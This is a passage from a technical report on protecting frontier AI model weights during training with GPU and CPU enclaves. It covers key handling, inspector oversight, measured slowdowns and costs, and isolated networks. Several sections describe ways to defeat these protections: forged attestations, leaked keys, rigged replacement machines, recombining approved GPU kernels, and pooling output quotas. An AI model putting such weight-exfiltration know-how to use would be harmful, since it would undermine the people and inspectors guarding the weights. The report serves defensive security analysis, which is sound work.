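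The attempt number would be easy to leave out by mistake. The usual encryption method, AES-GCM, combines a key with a starting value, and Vaswani and colleagues warn that using the same pair twice is catastrophic. Suppose Egret saves step 5,000, crashes, resumes from step 4,750 and reaches step 5,000 again with slightly different weights. If the software used the same key and starting value for both saves, anyone with the two files could cancel out the encryption and see how the two sets of weights differ. Beam's run recovered from a checkpoint 103 times, so this kind of reuse would happen often. It causes no visible error, and only a reviewer reading the code would find it.

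Other files can also leak. A confidential virtual machine's disk usually sits on the host's storage, so a temporary file that the training program writes in plaintext has already left the enclave. To check for such leaks before the real run, the developer can train a small model with a recognisable pattern in its weights, then search the host's disks for that pattern.

The keys are the hardest part. Some virtual-machine enclaves have no permanent storage, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a key service in such an enclave should run continuously and hold the keys in its encrypted memory. If every key enclave loses power at once, months of checkpoints become useless. At its highest security level, RAND accepts that risk and allows no means of recovering a lost key. Egret's developer can run key enclaves in several buildings and let them copy K to each other after checking attestations.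 It mustn't print K and put it in a safe, because anyone who opened the safe could decrypt every checkpoint.

### Resuming after a failure

When a server fails, a replacement starts the approved image, attests, receives the key for the latest checkpoint and resumes training. As in ordinary training, recovery has to work without a person, so the system checks the replacement against the approved list instead of waiting for someone to approve it.

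A damaged or altered shard fails its tag check, and the enclave does not load it. Disk errors look the same as tampering, so the run should go back to an earlier checkpoint and report the failure. An operator could also give the enclaves an old but valid checkpoint. ITX records in the attestation which checkpoint a job resumes from, so the parties can see if someone has rewound the job or started a second branch.

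ITX also lets several parties control whether a job resumes. Each party supplies a secret random number, and the security chip combines these numbers to make the checkpoint key. The chip needs all of them again to resume the job. Vaswani and colleagues had in mind hospitals or companies pooling data, but an inspector could be one of the parties. The inspector could then veto any restart without being able to read the weights. If a run restarted a hundred times, the inspector would need a very reliable machine to supply the number each time.

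A security update during a run changes the measurements, and the updated machines can't open the old checkpoints until somebody approves the new image. A dishonest approver could use this step to extract the weights by approving an image that loads a checkpoint and writes it out in plaintext. Every attestation would be valid, and the only trace would be one more hash on the approved list.

### Evaluating inside

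Egret's evaluators send prompts into an enclave and get text back. Reinforcement learning works the same way, with the model inside and the practice environments outside. Keeping testing software outside avoids repeated audits, because it changes weekly and would need a new audit each time if it ran next to the weights. External testers connect to an enclave and never receive a copy of the weights. Quantisation also happens inside an enclave.

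Some evaluations need more than text, such as the probabilities for each possible next token or the model's internal activity, but these outputs reveal more about the weights. RAND warns that even a simple function that returns one weight by its position can expose all the weights if someone calls it for every position. An unusual volume of output is the main sign of trouble, so the developer should cap output and have someone review anything that reaches the cap.

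### Handing over to deployment

When training ends, Egret's weights are in storage, encrypted under a checkpoint key. An enclave loads them, drops the optimiser's running averages, converts the weights to the format used to answer customers' queries, and encrypts the result under a new deployment key. It then checks the attestation of the deployment key service, which is also an enclave, encrypts the new 32-byte key with that service's public key, and sends it to the service. The encrypted weights can travel over any network, and plaintext never appears outside an enclave.

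ITX encrypts the finished model under a key that only the receivers named in the job's manifest can get. If that list includes an ordinary public key belonging to the developer, the developer can decrypt the model on a laptop, even if nothing else went wrong during training. For Egret, every receiver should therefore be an attested enclave running approved code, and reviewers should finalize the list before training begins.

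An operator might also try to present his own public key as the deployment service's. The enclave can detect this because the real key appears in a report signed by the hardware. If the handover code skips that check, the transfer succeeds and looks normal. The developer should test the handover beforehand with a false key and a worthless model.

After the handover, the key enclaves can erase K. If Egret followed the pruning rule in the earlier example, erasing K would make 83 sealed checkpoints totalling 1,162 TB unreadable at once. NIST's draft allows this kind of erasure here because those disks never held the data in plaintext. The developer may prefer to keep K so that it can build later models on Egret, in which case an inspector should keep counting the checkpoints as copies.

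### RAND's conditions for the top two levels

RAND calls for confidential computing at SL4, and SL5 includes everything in SL4. It sets three conditions:

- The enclave has protection against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights comes from inside the enclave and stays there.
- The enclave runs only code that reviewers have specified in advance, audited and signed.

Egret's procedure can meet the condition on keys, but physical protection is a problem. RAND noted in 2024 that GPU enclaves lacked it, and NVIDIA still excludes physical attacks from its threat model.

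The condition on code needs rewording for training. RAND describes code that decrypts the weights, runs inference and outputs only the model's response. A training program also has to write checkpoints and progress reports. A reasonable version would let the program output only sealed checkpoints and a short, fixed list of statistics.

At SL5, the highest security level, RAND expects the training environment to be on a completely isolated network, but it doesn't assume that training will take place in enclaves. It also outlines special devices that would hold the weights and never release them, though it leaves open whether and how such devices could synchronize their weights during training.

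### Who approves the code and the keys

RAND's rules for approving changes target thieves and disloyal staff. From SL3 up, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and making a full copy of the weights requires several approvals, including a senior executive's. SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours between proposing a change and approving it, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers can't get one approved overnight.

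These rules work well against one bad employee but do nothing to stop a developer that wants a hidden copy, because the developer employs all the approvers. It can wait 24 hours and collect as many signatures as the rules require. An inspector who receives only the attestations would see that an approved program ran, but the people he is there to check would have approved it.

The inspector therefore needs to read the code, build it himself, and hold one of the signatures that the key service requires before it accepts a new image. He needs to do the same for the key service's own code, or the developer could replace it with a version that doesn't require his signature. Vaswani and colleagues describe the reading and building steps for parties who don't trust each other. Each party reviews the training script and settings and confirms that they compile to the same program. The inspector needs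 only a veto over new images, not the power to start runs or read protected data.

Developers will dislike this, with some reason. Training code reveals a model's architecture and the methods behind it, which are valuable secrets and small enough to memorise. The inspector could read and build the code in a room at the developer's site, on computers that stay there, but would still leave with whatever he remembered. Developers will also worry about delays. If a bug stops a run on 6,000 GPUs and the fix has to wait a day, the idle hardware costs $288,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. It would help to approve a fallback image in advance and agree which settings engineers may change freely.

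### What researchers have to give up

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that companies can move any model into an enclave without changing code. Even if the model runs unchanged, making it run well is harder, because confidential mode disables many of the tools that engineers use to find out why a program is slow. It turns off detailed GPU profiling, which could reveal protected memory. GPU event timers also become unreliable and, according to Asad and Grunseid, can even return negative times. Some software uses these timers to select the fastest method for a calculation, so wrong timings lead it to select slower ones. Asad and Grunseid had to use a different clock.

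Debugging is also harder. When a training run goes wrong, engineers normally inspect the weights in the latest checkpoint or attach a debugger to the program. With Egret they can do neither. They have to guess which statistics might explain the fault, get reviewers to approve code that reports them, and wait. They can find many bugs beforehand by training a small model in plaintext with similar code, but some bugs appear only at full scale.

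Interpretability researchers lose the most because, according to RAND, much of the popular software for debugging and interpretability gives users full access to the weights. RAND proposes several substitutes. Researchers could send inputs through the model and gradients back through it without seeing what happens in between, which is enough for some kinds of fine-tuning. They could work freely in a sealed room with no outside connections. Or they could run any code they like on a server that strictly limits how much data comes out.

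The limits need care when the developer itself is under suspicion. As one example, RAND suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each researcher and a maximum of 50 accounts. A 4-bit copy of Egret takes up about 500 GB. One researcher would need more than 40 years to get it out, but 50 working together would need only

500 / (50 × 1) = 10 months

The quota is generous and safe for a security team worried about a single spy, but an inspector would treat all 50 accounts as belonging to the same suspect. RAND also suggests capping total output at 1% of the weights' size per year, which is much safer but would leave each of the 50 researchers with about 100 MB a year.

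### Has anyone done it?

No frontier developer appears to have publicly reported a full training run inside enclaves. One may have done it privately, since developers say little about their security. Asad and Grunseid trained models of 41 and about 43 billion weights on one eight-GPU server to measure speed, and did not test whether the protection holds. They also didn't measure training across several servers, which Egret would need from its first step.

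Some researchers have concluded that training inside enclaves isn't practical yet. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) notes that large models don't fit on one server, let alone in its enclave, and proposes checking the training afterwards. The company trains on ordinary hardware, regularly saves the state of the run, and gives its customer a hash of each save. The customer can then pick a few segments, have an enclave recompute them, and compare the results. This could show that the company did the training it promised, but not that nobody copied the weights, which would be in plaintext on the training machines throughout.

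## What training inside enclaves costs

Egret's GPUs would do arithmetic about as fast inside enclaves as they usually do. Asad and Grunseid measured almost no slowdown in that part of the work. Communication slows training down, because the GPUs have to encrypt everything they send each other and they exchange data constantly. Copies of the model combine their gradients after every step, and GPUs that share a layer also exchange activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer.

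### Why small messages are expensive

Every protected transfer takes a fixed setup time plus some time for each byte. On the link between CPU and GPU, Asad and Grunseid measured 3 to 6 microseconds (millionths of a second) to set up the encryption and about 0.1 nanoseconds per byte. Data moved at 9.64 GB per second in 64 MB pieces, but at 0.13 GB per second in 4 KB pieces. A single CPU core does the encryption for each GPU, and adding threads doesn't help. With 16 threads, transfers to the GPU slowed from 10.2 to 5.4 GB per second.

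The CPU also has to send the GPU a small message, called a command, to start each calculation. A protected command took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, and about 31 microseconds with eight GPUs in one protected group. A training step can involve thousands of commands, but software can record a long sequence once and replay it with a single command. In a simulation of text generation, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

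The links between GPUs follow the same pattern. A short write took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7, while large transfers lost 10 to 18% of their speed. Encryption is only part of the reason. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) compares Blackwell with Hopper, whose eight-GPU mode leaves these links unencrypted. Confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper. Verma and Drean attribute this delay to setup work in NVIDIA's firmware, which customers can't change. On Blackwell, the switches between the GPUs also stop adding up gradients, because the design no longer gives them access to plaintext, so the GPUs do the additions instead.

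### Ring all-reduce, step by step

The table shows three GPUs adding up their gradients with a ring all-reduce. GPU 0 sends to GPU 1, GPU 1 to GPU 2, and GPU 2 back to GPU 0. Each GPU starts with its gradient split into three pieces, each shown as a single number.

| | GPU 0 | GPU 1 | GPU 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 5, 1 | 4, 1, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After step 1 | 2, 5, 2 | 6, 1, 3 | 3, 3, 1 |
| After step 2 | 2, 8, 2 | 6, 1, 5 | 9, 3, 1 |
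| After step 3 | 9, 8, 2 | 6, 8, 5 | 9, 3, 5 |
| After step 4 | 9, 8, 5 | 9, 8, 5 | 9, 8, 5 |

In step 1, GPU 0 sends its first number to GPU 1, which adds it to its own first number (2 + 4 = 6). Meanwhile, GPU 1 sends its second number to GPU 2, and GPU 2 sends its third to GPU 0. In step 2, each GPU passes on the sum it just made, and each then holds one finished total. Steps 3 and 4 pass the totals around the ring until every GPU has all of them.

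In each of the ring's 2 × (n − 1) steps, a GPU encrypts one outgoing message and decrypts one incoming message, so a single all-reduce among n GPUs requires

2 × 2 × (n − 1) = 4 × (n − 1)

cryptographic operations per GPU. That is 8 for three GPUs, 12 for four and 28 for eight.

Training software normally runs many all-reduces per step. It collects gradients in a bucket as it works backwards through the layers, and starts an all-reduce whenever a bucket is full, so that the GPUs can communicate and compute at the same time. Lee and colleagues found that for GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI language model from 2019, this kept communication to at most 2.6% of an unprotected step. But the model needed 142 all-reduces per step. On four protected GPUs that means

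142 × 4 × (4 − 1) = 1,704

cryptographic operations, far too many to hide behind the arithmetic.

### Forty-one times slower, in an emulation

In a 2025 study, Lee and colleagues at the University of Southern California trained six models with data parallelism, in which every GPU has a full copy of the model. On four GPUs, a training step took on average 8.68 times as long with protection as without it, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. ResNet-50, an image classifier that needs only five all-reduces per step, took 3.29 times as long. On eight GPUs, a step took on average 16 times as long, and 81.8 times as long for GPT-2-XL.

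Larger buckets made protected training much faster. The default setting sent GPT-2-XL's gradients in about 145 transfers of 44 MB each. Raising the bucket size to 430 MB cut the number to 9, and each took only 1.6 times as long to protect, so the total time spent on protection fell by 90%. Doubling that size saved just one more transfer and made each much slower. At the best setting, the four-GPU run took 3.03 times as long as the unprotected one. The paper also reports that larger buckets made the protected run 7.31 times faster, which would leave a slowdown of 5.7, so 3.03 is best read as a rough figure.

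These tests emulated the encryption between GPUs because NVIDIA had not released drivers for training on several protected GPUs inside one virtual machine. Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs' ordinary processors. They used NVIDIA's native confidential mode only on a single H100, to check the emulation. The emulated times differed from the native ones by 1.3% on average for language models and by 13 to 16% for image classifiers. Because a single GPU has no other GPU to exchange gradients with, the check covered the link to the CPU but not the links between GPUs, which caused most of the slowdown.

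### Thirteen per cent slower, on real hardware

Asad and Grunseid ran each training job twice on the same machine, once with protection on and once with it off. The machine had eight B200 GPUs with native encryption on every link.

| Model | Number format | Unprotected step | Protected step | Longer by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 41 billion weights | 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Dense, 41 billion weights | 8-bit (FP8) | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
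| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 16-bit | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

Asad and Grunseid explain the 24% by saying that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the step but not the communication, which then takes up a larger share of it. In their test, though, the 8-bit step was slower than the 16-bit one even without protection. The software was probably not getting much benefit from the 8-bit format, so a developer who plans to train in FP8 should measure the overhead again.

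They also attribute the whole slowdown in training to encrypted communication, but their bandwidth measurements make this doubtful. A transfer that loses 18% of its speed takes 22% longer, so communication would have to take up about 60% of an ordinary step to make the step 13% longer. That is possible when eight GPUs share every layer, but fixed delays and the switches' lost ability to do addition probably contribute too. If so, faster encryption hardware would remove only part of the slowdown.

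Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low figures. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which runs models in enclaves for customers and has a similar interest, yet they measured larger losses. Throughput fell 21% when they fully fine-tuned a 70-billion-weight model on eight B300s, a newer version of the B200, so the same job would take 27% longer (1 / 0.79 = 1.27). On eight H200s, throughput for a 31-billion-weight model fell 18%, which means 22% more time. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, throughput fell about 30% on both systems because each step has less arithmetic to spread the fixed overhead over.

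These are single runs with different models and software, so they don't contradict the 13%. But they suggest that figure is towards the good end of what a developer should expect from one server.

### Why the two studies disagree

Most of the gap between 41.6 times and 1.13 times probably comes from the hardware. In the emulation, encryption competed with training for the GPU's processors. Authentication is especially awkward for a GPU because the standard method of computing a tag works one step at a time, and a GPU gets its speed from doing thousands of things at once. Lee and colleagues had to split the calculation into as many as 65,536 separate chains. Blackwell has dedicated circuits for this in its links, and a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* says the links run at or near full speed.

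The workloads were also very different. GPT-2-XL nearly filled each GPU's memory, so Lee and colleagues could give each GPU only one example at a time. The size of the gradients doesn't depend on the number of examples, so each GPU did only a little arithmetic before each large transfer of gradients. Asad and Grunseid's dense model had almost 14 seconds of work in each step.

The overhead also depends on how the software divides the model. When Lee and colleagues split GPT-2-XL's weights across two GPUs instead of giving each a full copy, protection added only 21% overhead, even in their emulation.

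The 2026 figures are therefore a much better guide for a developer with Blackwell servers. The 2025 figures are a reason for concern about chips without encryption hardware in their links, and an agreement between governments might have to cover many of those chips.

### From one machine to hundreds

Neither study went beyond one server, while Egret needs at least ten for a single copy. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between servers, so all the data goes through the CPU enclaves, where one core per GPU encrypts it. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second on the link between CPU and GPU in one test, and 3.5 GB per second in another, compared with 51.6 without protection. Verma and Drean measured 4 to 15 GB per second, depending on how the software set up the CPU's memory. Lee and colleagues expected encryption on the CPU to become the main bottleneck beyond eight GPUs.

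A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Egret's gradients take up 2 TB at 16 bits. If each copy of the model is split across 80 GPUs, each GPU holds 25 GB of gradients. In a ring all-reduce with the other copies, each GPU sends and receives almost twice that amount, or about 50 GB in each direction. An unprotected network running at 50 GB per second in each direction would take about one second. Suppose an ordinary step takes 20 seconds, including that second, and the software can't overlap any of the exchange with computation.

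| Protected route between machines | Exchange | Whole step | Longer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB/s in each direction at once | 5 s | 24 s | 20% |
| 10 GB/s shared by both directions | 10 s | 29 s | 45% |
| 3.5 GB/s shared by both directions | 29 s | 48 s | 140% |

These slowdowns add to the overhead inside each server. The calculation also leaves out the activations that the ten servers sharing a copy have to send each other. But good software would run some of the exchange during computation, and a developer could put more examples into each step, which adds arithmetic without adding gradients to exchange. Past some point, though, each extra example improves the model less.

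There seem to be no public measurements of confidential training across several machines. Superuser, a publication about open-source infrastructure, says Blackwell extends confidential computing to jobs on several machines, but gives no timings. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports throughput losses of 1 to 7.5%, but only for inference on a type of server that protects up to eight GPUs together.

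Rubin's rack-sized protected group doesn't settle the question yet. Although NVIDIA's product page says the system is in full production, VentureBeat's report on its encryption gives link speeds but no measured slowdown. Within the rack, each GPU can exchange 3.6 TB per second with the others over encrypted links, so most activations could stay on fast connections. Traffic between racks still goes over InfiniBand or Ethernet. If 72 GPUs shared a copy of Egret, each would hold 28 GB of gradients to exchange with other racks, slightly more than in the calculation above.

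The likely remedy is TDISP, the standard that would bring network cards inside the protected area. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that both the CPU and GPU must support it, and that any switch between them must be able to pass the encrypted traffic through. So a developer can't simply turn it on in an existing cluster.

### Reinforcement learning

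In reinforcement learning, the performance loss depends mostly on inference, since rollouts take up most of the time. Asad and Grunseid put the loss at 1 to 3% for well-configured inference on Blackwell and 30 to 40% for standard software. Much of the difference arose because the standard software makes the CPU wait for the GPU's result after each token, which can delay the next token in confidential mode. Moving this wait to a separate thread removed almost all of the loss on a single GPU.

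Protection slows older hardware more. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on one H100. Without protection, the GPU produced 18% more text with one model and 21% more with the other. They recommend setting aside 15 to 25% extra capacity.

Sending new weights to the inference machines should add little delay, even though Perplexity's fast method won't work. If 16 GPUs share a 2 TB copy of Egret, each has to receive 125 GB, which takes 12.5 seconds at 10 GB per second. That is negligible with an update every three hours.

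### The bill for a $500 million run

Suppose Egret's pretraining would take 90 days without protection and cost $500 million in computing, paid by the day. If protection makes the run 12% longer, the extra cost is

0.12 × $500 million = $60 million

and the run finishes 11 days later. The other rows of the table add the estimates for traffic between machines to that 12%.

| Assumption | Longer by | Extra cost | Length of run |
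|---|---|---|---|
| The one-server result holds for the whole cluster | 12% | $60 million | 101 days |
| Exchange at 10 GB/s in each direction | 32% | $160 million | 119 days |
| Exchange at 10 GB/s shared | 57% | $285 million | 141 days |
| Exchange at 3.5 GB/s shared | 152% | $760 million | 227 days |

A $60 million estimate for a run of this size assumes that protecting traffic between machines adds no cost. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because a developer facing that cost would redesign the training software first. The middle of the table seems a fair guess for today's hardware.

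A developer could narrow the range with a one-day test on 16 rented servers with eight GPUs each, which would cost about $12,000 at $4 per GPU-hour. The test needs some care because an earlier job can leave a GPU in a bad state. Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16% loss for this reason on a job that really loses 2%, and they now restart the machine before every run.

Memory and electricity add little to the cost. Confidential mode reserves about 700 MB on each B200, less than half a per cent of its memory, and the GPUs draw slightly less power because they spend more time waiting.

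### Saving and restarting

Encrypting a large checkpoint adds less overhead than its size suggests because the work is spread over many chips. If Egret trains on 1,024 GPUs and each saves an equal share of the 14 TB checkpoint, each GPU saves about 14 GB.

14,000 GB / 1,024 = 13.7 GB per GPU

13.7 GB / 10 GB per second ≈ 1.4 seconds

If all the GPUs share the work of saving a checkpoint, it would take about 4 seconds at 3.5 GB per second per GPU. If only the 80 GPUs holding one copy of the model save it, each has 175 GB to send, which takes 17.5 seconds at 10 GB per second. That is 0.5% of an hour, so hourly checkpoints are practical.

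The CPU enclave then has to encrypt the data again under the checkpoint key. Each of the 128 servers handles 109 GB. Asad and Grunseid give about 13.9 GB per second as the limit for one core, so eight cores could finish in a second if the memory is fast enough. Writing to storage will probably take much longer. The Solar Open cluster saved 1.3 TB in 18 seconds, and at that rate 14 TB would take over three minutes, with or without encryption.

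Restarts could add more time than saves do. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long a confidential virtual machine takes to start and attest. If these steps added five minutes to each of the 103 recoveries in Beam's pretraining, the total would be 8.6 hours, or 1.6% of the run.

### Costs outside the benchmarks

To get down to 12%, engineers have to find the operations that send too many small messages, choose new bucket sizes, and replace code that relies on the switches to add up gradients. Forty specialists at an assumed $500,000 a year would cost $20 million, which is small compared with the cost of computing, but they may be hard to hire. VentureBeat cites a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, and the research firm IDC in which 75% of respondents reported a skills gap and 84% had trouble validating attestations. The survey covered organisations in general,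 and few of them can have been training frontier models.

The limits on debugging and profiling also slow the work. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a development mode that keeps the encryption on but lets engineers use the GPU's performance counters. Egret's developer could use this mode to tune the software, but only with a worthless model, because its key service would refuse any GPU in that mode.

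The delay from an audit can cost more than the auditors' fees. A $500 million run that lasts 90 days costs $5.6 million a day. If the cluster stands idle for two weeks while reviewers finish reading the code, the developer loses $78 million, more than the 12% slowdown costs. Starting the review months ahead or having other work ready for the chips avoids most of this loss. A company racing a competitor could also value a lost month at far more than the computing bill.

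Developers may have to replace older chips. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with Hopper, so its earlier GPUs can't run Egret's procedure, and Hopper's eight-GPU mode works only in one type of air-cooled server. The CPUs need the right features too. Replacing 5,000 GPUs at an assumed $40,000 each would cost $200 million. A developer already about to build a new cluster would pay almost nothing extra. A rule that required enclaves for every large training run would most affect owners of older clusters, who could then use them only for smaller runs and other work.

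## Physical attacks, leaking code and isolated networks

Egret's developer would spend at least $60 million on training inside enclaves, yet the chipmakers don't claim to protect against someone who can open the server. A bank that rents servers can usually accept this risk, because the cloud company guards its buildings and would lose customers if caught tampering with their machines. An inspector who suspects the developer of hiding a copy is in a worse position, because the developer owns the building, the servers and the chips.

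### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers published at least four attacks on server enclaves in 2025 and 2026 that rely on physical access to the machine.

| Attack | Made public | Enclaves affected | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 2025 | Intel SGX on an older generation of servers | Captured data from protected memory |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on an older generation of servers | Captured data from protected memory |
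| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on current servers | Captured protected data, forged attestations and broke NVIDIA's GPU attestation |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel TDX, Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on current servers | On TDX, read and changed protected memory and faked a start-up measurement |

TEE.fail matters more for AI than the two attacks before it. SecurityWeek reports that it works against the latest confidential virtual machines, which NVIDIA's GPU protection relies on for trust. Egret would train in such machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the researchers forged an Intel attestation with nonsense measurements, and it still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. According to the same post, Intel can't repair the underlying weakness with a microcode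 update, the usual way to correct a processor after sale.

DDRop went further. The attacker must already control the server's software and needs brief physical access to the machine, with equipment that costs under $200, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). On Intel TDX, the researchers read a protected machine's private memory. They also switched a machine into debug mode, copied its memory in plaintext and restored everything, leaving no sign of tampering. They demonstrated these two results only in TDX's default mode. They also overwrote the measurement that a virtual machine uses to prove how it started, which would let a machine controlled by the attacker pass as a trusted one.

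For Egret, a forged attestation would do more damage than reading one server's memory. After a failure, the operator could present a rigged machine as the replacement, and the key service would send it the key to part of the latest checkpoint. The developer would need only one such machine, even if all 128 servers in the cluster were sound. An attack on one of the key enclaves would be worse, because they hold the run key K, which opens every sealed checkpoint.

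### How the chip makers replied

Intel and AMD both responded that their products are not meant to withstand such attacks. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position on WireTap and Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* describes an earlier problem, reported by researchers from KU Leuven and other universities, that the company also declined to fix.

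The makers treat software flaws differently from physical attacks. In August, Intel (2026) released firmware updates for several TDX flaws that it rated high severity. AMD has also made at least one exception for a physical attack, issuing fixes even though it considered the attack out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes the attack, which runs unauthorised code on the security processor that SEV-SNP depends on.

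The first of those fixes came out in November 2025, and AMD published its bulletin in August 2026. Vendors normally hold back the details to give customers time to update. But an inspector who relied on public bulletins could have spent nine months accepting attestations from unpatched machines without knowing about the flaw.

### Who can reach the server

The makers' position is reasonable if the adversary is an outside thief. Most thieves would look for an easier way in, because a physical attack requires getting into a guarded building, finding the right machine and, for DDRop, controlling its software too.

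Technicians are a harder problem because their job involves opening servers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo singles out insiders with legitimate physical access as a threat that better hardware could protect against. Until it does, the developer has to rely on cameras, on sending technicians in pairs, and on keeping the people who administer the software away from the machines. These measures matter because one person with both physical and administrative access could do everything DDRop requires.

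None of this restrains the developer, or a government behind it, because they can remove the guards, switch off the cameras and practise the attack on spare servers for as long as they like. Against them, an enclave on today's hardware makes copying the weights harder and perhaps slower, but it would be too weak to base a treaty on.

Attestation also doesn't show where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an ordinary encrypted connection. An attacker can divert a connection meant for a genuine server to a compromised machine without the sender noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems included one that Meta uses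 for WhatsApp.

Egret's servers constantly open connections to each other, so its developer should check which chip is at the other end as well as what software it runs. The key service could keep a list of the individual chips in the building and refuse all others. Giving the network no route to machines outside the building would also help.

### Approved code that leaks

Even if the hardware resists attack, the approved program may still leak the weights, by mistake or by design. NVIDIA says its technology doesn't protect against vulnerable code inside the enclave, an application that logs the data it handles, or a compromised administrator of attestation or key release.

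Even a small leak can expose the weights. If K is 32 bytes long, it fits in less than a line of text. A forgotten debugging command that writes K to a log would make all 83 of Egret's sealed checkpoints readable. Reviewers who look only for code that sends out terabytes would miss that command.

Code can also leak weights when each part of it is harmless on its own. A GPU runs kernels, small programs that each do one job, such as multiplying two tables of numbers or moving data within memory. The host computer controls which kernels run and in what order. A kernel that moves data and a kernel that returns results are both necessary, and each would pass a review. But they could return weights instead of results if the host ran them in the wrong order on the wrong data.

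Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) call these composition attacks in their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They found that current commercial AI chips have no mechanism to prevent such attacks, and they suggest two approaches.

The first is to attest the sequence of tasks. Reviewers approve an order of operations, and the chip's firmware blocks any departure from it. Ascend-CC, the research design for Huawei chips, already does something like this. This seems well suited to pretraining, which repeats nearly the same step many thousands of times. It is poorly suited to interpretability research, where researchers may want a new sequence every day.

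The second is to allow only fused kernels that reviewers have verified. A fused kernel combines many operations into one program, so a compromised host has fewer separate programs to rearrange. Reviewers check that it can't export protected data, alone or together with the other approved kernels. A developer can do this without help from the chip maker, though Thiergart and colleagues warn that it may make the software more complex. Changing the model's design would probably require rewriting and re-verifying some kernels.

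The draft does not settle whether either approach is practical for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability. Both are meant to stop a host from misusing approved code. If the developer approves a sequence or a fused kernel that leaks, the chip will still run it. An inspector would therefore have to approve the sequences and fused kernels as well as the disk images and settings.

### A network with no way out

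To isolate the weights, the developer puts all the machines that handle them on a separate network and restricts what can leave it. An attacker who breaks an enclave or finds a leak in approved code still has to get the weights off that network.

The SL5 draft, from the SL5 Task Force, describes such a network in some detail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says the task force is a group of AI company decision-makers, security researchers, data centre operators and others. The draft assumes an opponent comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, years to work and up to $1 billion to spend.

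The draft calls for two layers. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, and staff do most of their research there. Inside it are networks named Weight Enclaves. "Isolated weight network" is a less confusing name, since they are not trusted execution environments. Training, inference, fine-tuning and any interpretability work that reads the weights take place on these inner networks.

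The rules for an isolated weight network are strict:

- Only tested and signed code may run, and nobody may write and run code interactively.
- Each network stays within a single building, and two of them may not connect directly.
- Hardware limits the rate at which data can leave.
- Anything too large for that limit travels on encrypted drives.

The surrounding rooms have double-door entrances and no wireless devices, and two people with security clearance must be present whenever anyone is inside. The draft also recommends shielding the racks to cut their radio emissions by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of the original power.

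If Heron's developer had trained it this way, all the copies in the inventory would still have existed, including the plaintext checkpoints in storage and crash dumps in a debugging folder. But an engineer could not have added a machine in another building to the list of machines receiving reinforcement-learning updates, and a storage administrator working from home could not have downloaded a checkpoint. An isolated network is the most useful fallback for a developer that can't yet run a large job inside enclaves. It also avoids much of the slowdown, since the traffic between GPUs can stay unencrypted.

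That fallback would not meet the draft's requirements, which include both kinds of protection. Under the draft, chips must encrypt the links between them, block the host from accessing their memory and resist tampering wherever data is unencrypted. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether chips with all these features will be available in time.

The single-building rule would hurt the largest developers most. A run spread over two sites has to combine gradients between them, and Egret's gradients total 2 TB. An ordinary run with the 20-second steps assumed earlier synchronises 4,320 times a day. The draft mentions reinforcement learning that synchronises once a day by carrying drives between sites, but calls this speculative. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether training across distant sites is possible under their rules.

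Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. He proposed starting with small pilot facilities for inference but not pretraining. These could also serve as emergency shelters for models that turn out to need protection after training. Before a model reached such a shelter, its weights would have been unencrypted during training somewhere less secure.

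### How long a theft would take

The limit on outgoing data works because weights are large. The time a thief needs is

time = size of the copy / rate at which data can leave

At 100 KB per second, a 4-bit copy of a model with a trillion weights takes

500,000,000 KB / 100 KB per second = 5,000,000 seconds ≈ 58 days

The same model at 16 bits takes 231 days. The table adds some other items from earlier examples.

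| What leaves | Size | At 100 KB/s | At 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key | 32 bytes | Under a thousandth of a second | Under a thousandth of a second |
| One compressed reinforcement-learning update | 20 GB | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours |
| Weights at 4 bits | 500 GB | 58 days | 5.8 days |
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 TB | 231 days | 23 days |
| Full checkpoint | 14 TB | 4.4 years | 162 days |

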